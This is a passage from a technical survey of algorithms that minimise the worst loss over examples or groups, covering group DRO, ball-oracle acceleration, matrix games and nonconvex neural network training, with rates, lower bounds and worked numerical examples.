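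- The analysis of the weights then limits the average estimated loss of every example to four times that amount plus epsilon/8, or 5 epsilon/8.
- Over enough rounds, the estimates are close to the true losses.

The last step of the printed proof requires T to grow like 1/epsilon² because it bounds the variance of the estimates by a constant. That variance shrinks along with the loss, and accounting for this gives the stated 1/epsilon with somewhat different constants.

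For classification, epsilon = 0.49 is small enough for a majority vote to be right on every example, so the vote needs only on the order of log N predictors. If the loss is convex in the prediction, averaging the k predictions also works. If the prediction is also affine in w, we can average the parameters and keep a single model.

With the Perceptron, FOL needs about N + C rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, while sampling examples uniformly needs on the order of N × C. Uniform sampling is slower because the Perceptron changes w only when it makes a mistake, and if only one misclassified example is left, finding it takes N draws on average. For N = 100,000 and C = 1,000, these formulas give about 10⁵ and 10⁸ rounds. In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's experiments, the last network alone reached zero training error almost as soon as the vote did, which the theorem does not guarantee.

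### Group DRO and minimax group fairness

When the losses belong to groups, the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues uses one example per round, so it doesn't have to evaluate whole groups. It follows these steps.

1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply p_g by exp(η × the loss on that example) and rescale the weights.
3. Move w against the gradient of that loss, with a step proportional to p_g.

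In the bird data, this draws one of the 56 waterbirds on land in a quarter of the rounds. An earlier algorithm gave all the weight to the group with the highest estimated loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. A round of their own method takes little longer than a round of ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For convex losses, they prove that the expected gap at the average of the w's is at most of order N√((log N)/T), if we treat R and G as constants.

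Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, instead do a full training run in every round. They assume a weighted-training oracle, a procedure that finds the model with the smallest weighted loss for any weights on the examples. In each round, their algorithm calls the oracle with the current group weights, measures every group's error and applies the multiplicative weights update. It returns the models from all T rounds, to be used by picking one uniformly at random. The groups may overlap, and an example in several groups gets the sum of the weights it receives from each.

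The oracle makes r_w at most zero, so Diana and colleagues get a bound of (log N)/(2 epsilon²) rounds. For four groups and epsilon = 0.05, the bound is 277 training runs. It assumes equal starting weights, but the printed algorithm starts from each group's share of the data. With those starting weights, the regret proof gives the logarithm of one over the smallest share in place of log N. This roughly triples the bound for the group sizes in the bird data.

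A second algorithm minimises the average loss while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. It raises a group's weight in proportion to how far its error exceeds the limit, and lowers it when the error is below. The proven number of rounds is

(1/epsilon² + 2N)² / (4 epsilon²),

or about 17 million in the same case. A bound this large says little about how many rounds the method needs in practice.

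### How many samples do N groups need?

The factor N in Sagawa and colleagues' bound comes from drawing groups uniformly. We must then multiply the sampled gradient by N to represent the whole weighted loss, which makes the gradient very noisy. If we draw the group from p instead, the gradient of the sampled loss already has the right expected value. We then divide the loss by p_g when updating the weights p, as in FOL. *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2022) uses this to reduce the gap by a factor of about √N, which reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of N.

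Bounding the expected regret against each fixed group isn't enough for the proof, because the random draws also determine which group ends up worst. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) found problems of this kind in earlier analyses, including that of Soma and colleagues. They proved a bound that holds with high probability, using a method that adds a small number to p_g before dividing by it. The first version of Soma and colleagues' paper, *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, claimed a rate without the factor log N. Their 2025 revision keeps that rate only for a weaker measure of error, which does not bound the worst loss.

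Zhang and colleagues also analyse a method that draws one example from every group in each round. Bai and colleagues allow sampling from any number of groups r, from 1 to N, and r may change between rounds. They draw one group from p and r − 1 others uniformly, then divide each observed loss by the probability of observing it. The table shows the number of rounds and samples needed to reach a gap of epsilon, up to constant factors.

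| method | samples per round | rounds | total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | N² (log N)/epsilon² | N² (log N)/epsilon² |
| Zhang and colleagues, one group | 1 | N (log N)/epsilon² | N (log N)/epsilon² |
| Zhang and colleagues, all groups | N | (log N)/epsilon² | N (log N)/epsilon² |
| Bai and colleagues | r | N (log N)/(r epsilon²) | N (log N)/epsilon² |

For 100 groups and epsilon = 0.05, the formulas give 18 million samples for uniform sampling and 184,000 for the others. The smaller total is within a factor of log N of the proven minimum. Drawing more groups per round doesn't reduce this total, but it saves time. In Bai and colleagues' tests on artificial and medical data, a method with one sample per round reached the same worst loss as their method with a varying r using about as many samples, but took 6 to 13 times as long.

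These totals describe the hardest problems, where many groups have nearly equal losses. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that at every w, some set of at most β groups has losses at least λ above all the others. Their algorithm first draws examples from every group to estimate which groups are in the top set, then plays the game only with those. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, and again treating R and G as fixed, it needs

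Nd/λ² + β (log N)/epsilon²

samples. With 100 groups, β = 5, λ = 0.2, d = 10 and epsilon = 0.01, this is about 255,000, compared with 4.6 million for the general bound. With a million parameters, the first term alone is 2.5 billion. Nguyen and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm whose bound does not contain d, for cases where epsilon is much smaller than λ.

The condition has to allow for at least two groups in any interesting problem. If β were 1, the same group would have the worst loss at every w because the losses are continuous, so we could train on that group alone.

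All these bounds assume that we can draw unlimited fresh examples from each group. With only 56 pictures in a group, the algorithm must reuse them, and the bounds then apply to the worst loss on the training data. If we can evaluate N convex losses exactly, other methods do better. Carmon and Hausler's method, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, needs about N/epsilon^(2/3) + 1/epsilon² evaluations of a loss and its gradient, ignoring logarithmic factors.

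The game also adapts easily to less extreme objectives. Zhang and colleagues cap each weight at 1/k, so the p-player's best reply spreads the weight over the k largest losses. The method then minimises the average of those k losses, and a single group with very noisy labels can't take all the weight.

### What fails when the losses are not convex

Without convexity, the result can depend on whether the model or the weights are chosen first. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the best model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives a model with a worst loss of 1, whatever the weights. An example with only three models can show how this happens.

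| | first loss | second loss | worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| model B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| model C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose A has losses 0 and 1, B has losses 1 and 0, and C has 0.6 for both. With weight p on the first loss and 1 − p on the second, their weighted losses are 1 − p, p and 0.6. Either A or B is always at 0.5 or below, so minimising the weighted loss never selects C, even though C has the smallest worst loss. The smallest weighted loss, D(p), reaches at most 0.5 (at p = 0.5), which is 0.1 below C's worst loss. This difference is the duality gap. If the losses are smooth and C is a local minimum of the worst loss, C still satisfies the first-order condition, which makes it a stationary point of some weighted loss but not its minimiser.

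The regret argument uses convexity only in its first line, to bound the loss of the averaged model by the average loss of the models w_t. Without convexity, the rest still holds if the oracle is exact, so for every i, the average of f_i(w_t) over the rounds is at most F* plus r_p. This bounds the expected loss of a randomised mixture, which picks one of the T models at random. In the example, the algorithm alternates between A and B, and the mixture has an expected loss of 0.5 on both data points, which is better than C, the best single model.

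Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on how we use it. Suppose the two losses are the error rates of two groups of people. If we draw a new model for every prediction, both groups have an error rate of about 50%, but if we draw one model and keep it, one group has an error rate of 0% and the other has an error rate of 100%.

Averaging the parameters of A and B doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting model could have any losses. Averaging their predictions works if the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss is, even when the model is a neural network. However, each prediction then requires running all the models in the mixture, or a random subset of them as in FOL.

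The assumption of an exact oracle is a more serious problem. Diana and colleagues have an exact oracle for least-squares regression. They use heuristics for classification, because there is no efficient general algorithm for minimising the number of classification errors. If every training run came within δ of the smallest weighted loss, r_w would be at most δ and the final guarantee would weaken only by that amount, but heuristics don't guarantee any such δ.

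For gradient methods on nonconvex losses, the available theorems guarantee only approximate stationarity. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, study smooth games in which the p-player's objective may not be concave. When the objective is linear in p, as the weighted loss is, their bound is of order 1/epsilon⁶ samples. This bound is larger than in the convex case, and it is less informative because epsilon limits the size of the gradients instead of the gap in the worst loss.

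Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless train neural networks with their update and keep a single checkpoint. Neither the guarantee for averaged parameters nor the one for mixtures applies to that checkpoint.

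## How many passes over the data does the worst loss require?

Suppose we have a million convex losses, each Lipschitz with constant 1, and start within distance 1 of a minimiser. To bring the average loss within epsilon = 0.01 of its minimum, stochastic gradient descent needs about 1/epsilon² = 10,000 steps, each using the gradient of one randomly chosen loss. That is about a hundredth of a pass, and a billion losses would need no more steps. For the worst loss, the subgradient method also needs about 10,000 steps, but each step evaluates every loss, so it makes about 10,000 passes.

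Better methods close much of this gap, but none can close it completely. Constant and logarithmic factors also matter, although these counts ignore them.

### Why a random example is not enough

The gradient of a randomly chosen example's loss equals the gradient of the average loss in expectation, but this does not hold for the worst loss. In the small example, steps based on randomly chosen examples would stay around w = 2, where the three gradients average to zero, even though moving w could still reduce the worst loss.

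Taking steps to reduce the largest loss in each random batch does not minimise the worst loss over the whole dataset. A batch of 1,000 out of a million losses has a 0.1% chance of containing the largest one. In expectation, these steps lower the average, over all possible batches, of the largest loss in each batch. That average can be far below the worst loss if only a few examples have high losses.

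Log-sum-exp smoothing has the same difficulty. We could estimate the smoothed gradient by drawing example i with probability p_i, its weight in that gradient, but each weight depends on all N losses, so computing even one takes a full pass over the data.

Reweighting methods avoid a full pass over the data by storing the weights, but to update them they must estimate all N losses from samples. If one example i is drawn uniformly, the estimate is N f_i for that example's loss and zero for the others. For a loss equal to 1, the estimate is N with probability 1/N and otherwise 0, so its mean is 1 and its variance is N − 1. Averaging k draws divides the variance by k but takes k times as many loss evaluations.

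Carmon and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that, for every known estimator, the variance times the number of evaluations is at least of order N. The best general guarantee for these methods is therefore N/epsilon² evaluations, the same as for the subgradient method.

### A chain that takes many passes to uncover

In the same paper, Carmon and colleagues proved a lower bound. For any algorithm that evaluates one loss at a time, there are N convex losses with Lipschitz constant 1 for which it needs on the order of

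N/epsilon^(2/3) + 1/epsilon²

evaluations. The bound holds for randomised algorithms, and even if each evaluation also returns higher derivatives.

The proof hides a chain of T losses among N − T losses that are always zero. Let the parameters be x_1, ..., x_T and fix x_0 = 1/√T. Without the optional smoothing, the i-th loss in the chain is

max(0, |x_i − x_{i−1}|/2 − α), where α = 1/(4T^(3/2)).

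All the losses are zero when every x_i equals 1/√T, a point at distance 1 from the origin. At the origin, only the first loss in the chain is positive. The others have zero value and zero gradient, and α keeps them at zero when the parameters move slightly.

The losses come in random order, so finding the first link takes about N/2 evaluations on average. Its gradient gives the direction of x_1. Moving in that direction makes the second loss positive, and the search through the remaining candidates starts again. Guessing the later directions doesn't help. The proof also rotates the coordinates at random in a space with many more dimensions, so a guess has almost no component along the next direction, too little to exceed α.

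Stopping before the end of the chain leaves a large loss. If x_T is still near zero, the values fall from 1/√T to about zero over T links, so at least one link has a difference of about 1/T^(3/2). After allowing for α, the worst loss is at least 1/(8T^(3/2)), which equals epsilon when the chain has T = 1/(4 epsilon^(2/3)) links. Finding each link takes on the order of N evaluations, which gives the first term of the bound, N/epsilon^(2/3). The 1/epsilon² term is the known lower bound for a single non-smooth function.

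For epsilon = 0.01, the chain has only five links, and the constants in the proof give a lower bound of less than a quarter of a pass. The result therefore shows how the number of passes grows as epsilon shrinks, but not how many a particular problem needs. The hard problems also have on the order of 1/epsilon² parameters, and the centre-of-gravity method can do better when there are only a few.

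Carmon and colleagues also show what a faster method must do.

- It must evaluate losses as well as gradients. Suppose f_i = π(i) − x_i, where π is an unknown ordering of the numbers 1 to N. The gradients are the same for every ordering, so they contain no information about which loss is largest.
- It must evaluate different losses at different points. If all N losses are identical, evaluating all of them at one point gives no more information than evaluating one.
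- It must make random choices, because deterministic methods need on the order of N/epsilon² evaluations for some non-smooth losses.

### Staying inside a small ball

The method that matches the first term of the lower bound starts from log-sum-exp smoothing with temperature tau = epsilon/(2 log N). Computing the weights at a point c takes one pass. The losses have Lipschitz constant 1, so if w is within distance tau of c, each loss differs by at most tau between the two points. Each exp(f_i/tau) therefore changes by at most a factor of e, and each weight by at most a factor of e². The weights computed at c remain roughly right while w stays within this distance, so one pass can support many steps.

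Drawing i from the centre's weights p(c) and following ∇f_i(w) would still give a biased gradient, because the weights are only roughly right. Carmon and colleagues remove this bias by minimising a different function inside the ball,

Γ(w) = tau Σ p_i(c) exp([f_i(w) − f_i(c)]/tau).

Substituting the formula for p_i(c) gives

Γ(w) = tau exp([F_tau(w) − F_tau(c)]/tau).

This "exponentiated" objective increases whenever F_tau does, so both have the same minimiser in the ball. But Γ is a sum with fixed weights, so we can sample it like an average loss. We draw i from p(c) and follow

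exp([f_i(w) − f_i(c)]/tau) ∇f_i(w).

We already know f_i(c) from the pass at the centre, so a step requires only f_i and its gradient at w. Inside the ball, the exponential factor stays between 1/e and e, so it doesn't make the stochastic gradients unstable, as exponentials often do.

The balls are small. For a million losses and epsilon = 0.01, tau is about 0.00036, so moving the centre a distance of 1 in a straight line could take about 2,800 balls. In general, covering a distance R this way takes R/r balls of radius r, but an accelerated scheme needs only about (R/r)^(2/3). Each round has four steps.

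1. Take a weighted average of two points x and v as the centre c, and evaluate all N losses there.
2. Minimise F_tau(w) + (λ/2)‖w − c‖² inside the ball by sampling. The quadratic penalty can go into every f_i, so the same estimator works.
3. Make the result the new x.
4. Move v in the direction from c to x, usually much further than x itself moved.

The method sets λ by bisection so that the new x is near the edge of the ball. This requires solving the problem in step 2 for several values of λ.

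The exponent 2/3 is easiest to see in the version that Carmon and colleagues published in 2023. Up to constants, the remaining gap is at most (R² − S)/A, where A and S are the method's running totals. For a chosen θ, each round either multiplies A by about 1 + θ or, if the step reaches the edge of the ball, adds about (r/θ)² to S. About 1/θ rounds of the first kind make A large enough, up to a logarithmic factor. S cannot exceed R², so there are at most about (θR/r)² rounds of the second kind. Choosing θ = (r/R)^(2/3) makes both counts equal to (R/r)^(2/3). With R = 1 and r close to epsilon, this is about 1/epsilon^(2/3) balls, each requiring roughly one pass over the data at its centre.

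The sampling inside the balls adds a second term. The accelerated scheme requires an accurate minimiser in each ball, and finding one may take 1/epsilon² samples, so the total is

N/epsilon^(2/3) + 1/epsilon^(8/3).

At epsilon = 0.01, the second term is about 215,000 evaluations, which is about a fifth of a pass over a million losses or 215 passes over a thousand losses.

If the losses are smooth with constant 1/epsilon, variance reduction lowers the second term to √N/epsilon. It occasionally computes the full gradient at a reference point and uses samples only to estimate how the gradient has changed since then. The smoothness requirement is weak, since every convex loss with Lipschitz constant 1 is within epsilon/2 of a function that satisfies it. However, computing that function can take 1/epsilon or more evaluations of the original loss.

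### Rejection sampling

Asi, Carmon and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods*, reduced the second term to 1/epsilon² without assuming smoothness, which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. They sample from the current weights p(w) exactly, although they know only p(c). They draw i from p(c), evaluate f_i(w), and accept i with probability

exp([f_i(w) − f_i(c) − tau]/tau).

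If the sampler rejects i, it draws again. The product of p_i(c) and the acceptance probability is proportional to exp(f_i(w)/tau), so the accepted examples are distributed according to the weights at w. The gradient of an accepted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of F_tau itself. Inside the ball, the acceptance probability is at least e^(−2), so a sample takes at most 7.4 draws on average.

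Unbiased gradients do not make the result of a short run unbiased. A few steps of stochastic gradient descent end, on average, some distance from the minimiser, and the accelerated scheme tolerates random errors much better than systematic ones. Asi and colleagues reduce the systematic error by randomising the length of the run. Let x_j be the result after 2^j steps. They pick a level J that equals j with probability 1/2^j, and return

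x_0 + 2^J (x_J − x_{J−1}).

If 2^J is above a chosen maximum, the estimate is x_0. In the expected value, the factor 2^J cancels the probability of picking that level, so the intermediate results cancel when the differences are added, leaving only the result of the longest run allowed. Level j takes 2^j steps with probability 1/2^j, so it adds one step to the expected number. With a maximum of 1,024 steps, the estimate has the bias of a 1,024-step run but takes only about ten steps on average. Its variance is larger, but averaging several estimates reduces it.

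For a thousand losses and epsilon = 0.01, this lowers the total from about 237 passes to 32. With fewer than about 1/epsilon^(4/3) losses (464 here), the 1/epsilon² term is larger, and minimising the worst loss takes about as many evaluations as minimising the average, up to logarithmic factors.

### Larger balls with tangents

The ball has to be small because the method treats each loss as constant inside it. If the losses are smooth, tangents are more accurate. In 2023, Carmon and colleagues replaced f_i(c) in the rejection step by

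f_i(c) + ∇f_i(c) · (w − c).

For losses with smoothness constant L, this differs from f_i(w) by at most (L/2)‖w − c‖². The error stays below tau in a ball of radius about √(tau/L) instead of tau. With L = 1, a million losses and epsilon = 0.01, the radius grows from 0.00036 to 0.019, about 53 times as large. The accelerated scheme then needs on the order of 1/epsilon^(1/3) balls, and the total number of evaluations is

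N/epsilon^(1/3) + 1/epsilon².

For large N, the first term again matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so later work can improve it only by such factors unless it makes further assumptions.

With tangents, the weights depend on N inner products ∇f_i(c) · (w − c), which change with every step. Computing them exactly takes time Nd, often as long as a pass. Carmon and colleagues estimate them by compressing the gradients with random sketches, which are much shorter vectors that approximately preserve inner products. They update the estimates as w moves, and the time this takes depends on the total distance w travels. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent moves back and forth too much, so they evaluate gradients at the running average of its points, which moves less and less as the run goes on.

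Rejection sampling also prevents errors in the sketches from affecting the result. As long as the estimates are accurate to within about tau, the accepted examples have exactly the right probabilities, whatever the random sketch. Later points depend on earlier samples, so without this correction they could also depend on the sketch's random choices, and the sketch's accuracy guarantee might no longer hold.

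The sketches add about N/epsilon^(4/3) operations. The evaluations take at least about Nd/epsilon^(1/3) operations, so the extra time is small if the number of parameters d is well above 1/epsilon, which is 100 in the example.

### The rates compared

The table assumes convex losses with Lipschitz constant 1 and a minimiser within distance 1 of the start. The last column gives the leading term for N = 1,000,000 and epsilon = 0.01.

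| method | smoothness constant needed | evaluations | passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| subgradient method | none | N/epsilon² | 10,000 |
| reweighting with samples | none | N/epsilon² | 10,000 |
| accelerated descent on the smoothed loss | 1/epsilon | N/epsilon | 100 |
| ball method, exponentiated objective | none | N/epsilon^(2/3) + 1/epsilon^(8/3) | 22 |
| ball method, variance reduction | 1/epsilon | N/epsilon^(2/3) + √N/epsilon | 22 |
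| ball method, rejection sampling | none | N/epsilon^(2/3) + 1/epsilon² | 22 |
| accelerated linearisation | 1 | N/√epsilon, plus a quadratic program per step | 10 |
| ball method with tangents | 1 | N/epsilon^(1/3) + 1/epsilon², plus sketching | 5 |
| lower bound | none | N/epsilon^(2/3) + 1/epsilon² | 22 |
| lower bound | 1 | N/epsilon^(1/3) + √(N/epsilon) | 5 |

The ranking of the two methods changes once we include the logarithms. The theorem for the first ball method has a leading term of K^(2/3) (log K)² passes, where K = (log N)/epsilon. Here K is about 1,380, so the 22 passes become about 6,500. Accelerated descent on the smoothed loss has only an extra factor of √(log N), which raises its 100 passes to about 370. At this accuracy, accelerated descent has the better guarantee if the losses are smooth enough for it. Both figures omit constants and are worst-case bounds, so either method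 may finish sooner on a real problem.

The ball method also has practical drawbacks, which Carmon and colleagues list themselves. The radius depends on epsilon and the Lipschitz constant, and neither is usually known in advance, so the user has to tune it. A radius as small as the theory requires would probably make progress very slow at the start, when w is far from the minimum. The bisection also solves many ball problems just to choose λ. Carmon and colleagues expect the gradient estimator and the accelerated scheme to be the most useful parts for a practical version.

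Asi and colleagues did not implement their method, and they consider the accelerated scheme it relies on impractical in its current form. The 2023 version damps the accelerated steps to avoid the bisection in the outer scheme, but it uses another bisection inside each ball.

### Linear losses

Most of the progress since 2023 concerns linear losses, f_i(w) = a_i · w, which include the hard-margin support vector machine. Evaluating each loss and its gradient once reveals the whole problem, so the number of evaluations is not a useful measure. Researchers instead count products with the matrix A, whose rows are the a_i, and with its transpose Aᵀ. Aw gives all N losses, and Aᵀp gives the weighted gradient. Computing both takes about one pass over the data. The linear problem is called a matrix game because the matrix A defines its payoff, p · Aw.

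Since the early 2000s, the best methods had needed on the order of 1/epsilon products. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) lowered this to 1/epsilon^(7/9) when w lies in a ball, as it does for support vector machines, and to 1/epsilon^(8/9) when w is a set of weights that sum to one. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026) reached 1/epsilon^(2/3) in both cases. At epsilon = 0.01, the three rates for a support vector machine work out to 100, 36 and 22 products.

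These methods build an approximation of A as they run. If a product does little to improve the current solution, it must have revealed something new about A, which the algorithm adds to the approximation for use in later steps. A contains a limited amount of information, so the number of such products is also limited.

The exponent 2/3 cannot be improved when the matrix is large enough. The matrix needs at least on the order of 1/epsilon^(2/3) rows and columns, up to logarithms, because an algorithm could read out a smaller matrix in full with fewer products. *The Oracle Complexity of Simplex-based Matrix Games* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2024) proved matching lower bounds for deterministic algorithms, up to logarithms. *Randomized Matvec Lower Bounds for Simplex-Based Matrix Games* (Wu and Fang, 2026) extended them to randomised algorithms that must return both w and p. An automated research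 system did nearly all the work on the proof of that extension.

Using fewer products does not necessarily reduce computing time, because maintaining the approximation of A also takes work. Karmarkar and colleagues did not claim a faster running time. Six months later, the same authors addressed running time in *Fast, Parallel, Query-Efficient Binary Classification* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2026), using a ball method for the support vector machine. Inside each ball, they reduce the problem to linear systems and solve them with random sketches. The number of products is still about 1/epsilon^(2/3), and the total work is that number times the number of non-zero entries in A, plus 1/epsilon².

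Whether this is an improvement depends on how sparse the data are. The next table gives the number of operations for a million examples with 1,000 features and epsilon = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In the sparse case, each example has ten non-zero features.

| method | dense data | sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| sampling rows and columns, with variance reduction | 4.2 billion | 0.34 billion |
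| ball method with tangents (2023) | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| ball method with linear systems (2026) | 22 billion | 0.24 billion |

The 2023 method has the lowest bound for the dense data, and the 2026 method has the lowest for the sparse data. A variant of the 2026 method is easier to run in parallel because it needs about 1/epsilon^(2/3) sequential rounds of computation, compared with 1/epsilon for the best earlier first-order methods. However, the part of its total work that does not depend on the size of the data set grows somewhat faster than 1/epsilon².

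## What changes when the model is a neural network?

The rates in the last section assume convex losses, which neural networks generally do not have. Without convexity, a stationary point may not be a minimum, so theorems about networks can usually guarantee only that a method gets close to a stationary point.

### Weak convexity

A function is weakly convex with constant ρ if adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex. Any function that is smooth with constant L is weakly convex with ρ = L, because its curvature is never below −L and the added term has curvature L in every direction.

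The worst loss inherits this property from smooth individual losses, since the quadratic can go inside the maximum:

F(w) + (L/2)‖w‖² = max_i [f_i(w) + (L/2)‖w‖²].

The right-hand side is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex.

Suppose a model outputs w² and the target is 1. The absolute error is the larger of w² − 1 and 1 − w², both smooth with constant 2. Adding w² gives the larger of 2w² − 1 and 1, which is flat between w = −1 and w = 1 and rises on both sides. The error itself has minima at the kinks, w = −1 and w = 1. It also has a smooth peak at w = 0, where the derivative is zero, so a stationary point can be a local maximum.

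### Near-stationarity and the Moreau envelope

At w = 1.01 the error in this example has slope 2.02, although a minimum is only 0.01 away. The Moreau envelope gives a measure that shrinks near a kink. With the scaling that Li and Pan (2026), in *Optimal Oracle Complexity for Weakly Convex Optimization*, use, it is

min over z of [F(z) + ρ‖z − w‖²].

The penalty is strong enough to make this problem convex with a single solution, ẑ. The envelope is smooth and has gradient 2ρ(w − ẑ). We call w nearly stationary with accuracy epsilon if this gradient has norm at most epsilon.

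In that case, ẑ is within epsilon/(2ρ) of w. The vector 2ρ(w − ẑ) is also a subgradient of F at ẑ, because ẑ minimises the penalised problem. So even if F has a large gradient at w, a nearby point has a small subgradient. At w = 1.01, with ρ = 2, ẑ is 1 and the envelope's gradient is 0.04.

Computing ẑ would mean solving another worst-loss problem, so the envelope is mainly a tool for proofs.

### How many steps a stationary point takes

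Suppose F is Lipschitz with constant G and its starting value is at most Δ above its lowest value. The subgradient method then takes on the order of ρG²Δ/epsilon⁴ steps to find a nearly stationary point. Li and Pan prove that, for small enough epsilon, no method that learns about F only from its values and subgradients has a better general guarantee. Their August 2026 version covers deterministic methods, and a November revision adds randomised ones. The bound holds even if every query returns the whole subdifferential. For smooth nonconvex functions, on the order of 1/epsilon² steps are enough.

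The hard function consists of linked blocks, each containing a maximum of affine functions. Each query reveals at most a few new coordinates, and a block becomes active only after the method has made enough progress on the previous one. There are on the order of ρΔ/epsilon² blocks with G²/epsilon² coordinates each, and multiplying these two numbers gives the bound.

With ρ = G = Δ = 1 and epsilon = 0.001, the two rates are 10¹² and 10⁶, but the proven bound has a constant of 2⁻²⁹, so at this accuracy it guarantees only that about 1,900 queries are necessary. The bound establishes how fast the number of queries grows, but it doesn't predict how many steps a given network needs.

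As in the convex case, linearisation avoids the bound by using each loss separately. Its model is never below F and has curvature at least L, so a step s lowers F by at least (L/2)‖s‖². Since F can fall by at most Δ, some step within about 2LΔ/epsilon² steps must have length at most epsilon/L, and the weighted gradient that produced it then has length at most epsilon. For 60,000 images and a million parameters, though, the gradients for a single step contain 60 billion numbers.

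Khan and Xu compare the rates of methods that use random samples to update both w and the weights p. With N data points and smooth losses, the best general rate in their comparison is √N/epsilon⁴, where epsilon bounds the gradients for both w and p. Their own method has a rate of √N/epsilon⁵ for a class of weakly convex losses with kinks. If every data point is a separate loss, the constants omitted from these rates also grow with N, because writing the weighted loss as an average multiplies each term by N.

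### When the network has kinks of its own

A network with ReLUs may not have weakly convex losses. The earlier example (|w| − 1)² has a peak at 0, where the slope drops suddenly from 2 to −2. Adding a quadratic cannot remove this drop, because a quadratic has no kink.

Rounding off the corner over a width δ makes the loss weakly convex again, but with ρ of order 1/δ, and the number of steps grows in proportion to ρ. Li and Pan recall an earlier result that, for any fixed number of steps, there is a ρ large enough that no deterministic first-order method can guarantee getting near a nearly stationary point within that many steps.

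Goldstein stationarity is an easier target. It requires only that some weighted average of gradients from within a small distance of w is close to zero. Randomised methods can find such a point in a number of steps that does not depend on the number of parameters, while deterministic methods cannot. However, the point they find may have no stationary point nearby.

Automatic differentiation returns vectors from a conservative field. If the parameters stay bounded and the step sizes shrink suitably, methods that follow these vectors approach points where the field contains zero. This guarantee holds only in the limit, with no convergence rate, and such points need not be stationary.

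### One example drives each update

All examples share the network's parameters, so a step that lowers one loss can raise others. A small step of size α against the gradient of loss i changes loss j by about −α ∇f_i · ∇f_j, which is an increase when the inner product of the two gradients is negative. A step on the average loss takes every example's gradient into account, while a step on the worst loss uses only the worst example's gradient. If another example then becomes the worst, the next step may undo the first.

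### The largest loss in a batch

Using the largest loss in each batch is cheaper than evaluating every loss, but most batches miss the worst example. Suppose that one of 60,000 examples has a loss of 10 and all the others have a loss of 0.1. A batch of 64 contains the bad example with probability 64/60,000, or about once in 938 batches. The expected largest loss in a batch is

0.1 + 9.9 × 64/60,000 = 0.11,

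while the true worst loss is 10. For an even chance of containing the bad example, a batch would need 30,000 examples.

Training on each batch's largest loss minimises a weighted average of the losses rather than the worst loss. Each loss is weighted by the probability that it is the largest in a batch. For the r-th largest loss overall, this is close to q(1 − q)^(r−1), where q = 64/60,000, so the 938 largest losses share about 63% of the weight. The bad example gets 64 times its weight in the average loss, but only about a thousandth of its weight in the worst loss.

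Enaieh and Fercoq say the main challenge in reducing their method's computation is to estimate the maximum efficiently and with low bias.

### Out-of-date losses

Storing the last known loss of each example and sampling the large ones avoids a full pass, but each stored loss becomes outdated once the model is updated. With uniform batches of 64, an average of 938 steps pass between two evaluations of the same example. The sampler soon corrects a stored loss that is too high because it draws that example often, but a loss that is too low stays wrong for longer because the example is rarely drawn. Some uniform sampling, as in Focused Online Learning, limits the delay before such errors are corrected.

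*Predictive Batch Scheduling* (Rasal, 2026) argues that storing losses takes too much memory for very large data sets. But a billion losses need only about 4 gigabytes, so keeping them up to date is the greater difficulty. Rasal predicts each text's loss instead of storing it, using four features such as the share of rare tokens. The correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.44 at the last checkpoint and 0.001 at an earlier one, which is weak evidence for or against the method. The language model's reported evaluation loss of 0.005 is implausible for ordinary text, because it implies that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 99.5%.

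### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of gradients, often 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new gradient. Suppose w approaches a kink where the slope changes from −5 to 5. After w crosses the kink, the average takes seven new gradients to change sign, so the first six steps still move w away from the kink. Averaging can also help when steps alternate between the two walls of a valley, because it cancels much of the movement across the valley.

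The optimiser Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The newest gradient usually has a weight of 0.1 in the first average, and its square has a weight of 0.001 in the second. If a parameter's gradient has long been zero and a new worst example changes it to g, the numerator is 0.1g and the denominator is about 0.03|g|, so the first step is about three times the usual size, however small g is.

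### Training a network directly on the worst loss

Enaieh and Fercoq avoided the bias that batches introduce by tracking the maximum loss over all 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their network has three layers. The first scales every pixel value and its negative, the second adds weights to these and takes the smallest sum for each of 500 units, and the third takes the largest sum for each digit. A subgradient has at most ten non-zero entries per layer, one for each digit.

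A binary tree stores the values being compared. It is like the one in Focused Online Learning, except that each node holds the larger of its two children's values instead of their sum, so the root holds the maximum. If one of 60,000 values changes, only the 16 or so nodes above it need updating. The network's own minima and maxima use similar trees.

A changed parameter can still affect many images, so a step took 3.48 seconds, compared with 18.96 seconds for updates that made no use of the zeros. Updating the first layer only once every 100 steps reduced this to 0.12 seconds. At that speed, 200,000 steps take about 7 hours, instead of 44 days at 18.96 seconds per step. But the trees raised memory use from 10 to 513 gigabytes.

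The run described earlier, which used Polyak steps for its first half, reduced the worst cross-entropy to about 1.64, compared with 2.30 when every class has equal probability. A worst loss below log 2, or 0.69, would guarantee that the network classifies every training image correctly, because each true label would have a probability above one half. At 1.64, the worst image's true label has a probability of 19%, and the network misclassifies 8.5% of the training images.

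The paper's appendix compares this run with training on the average loss.

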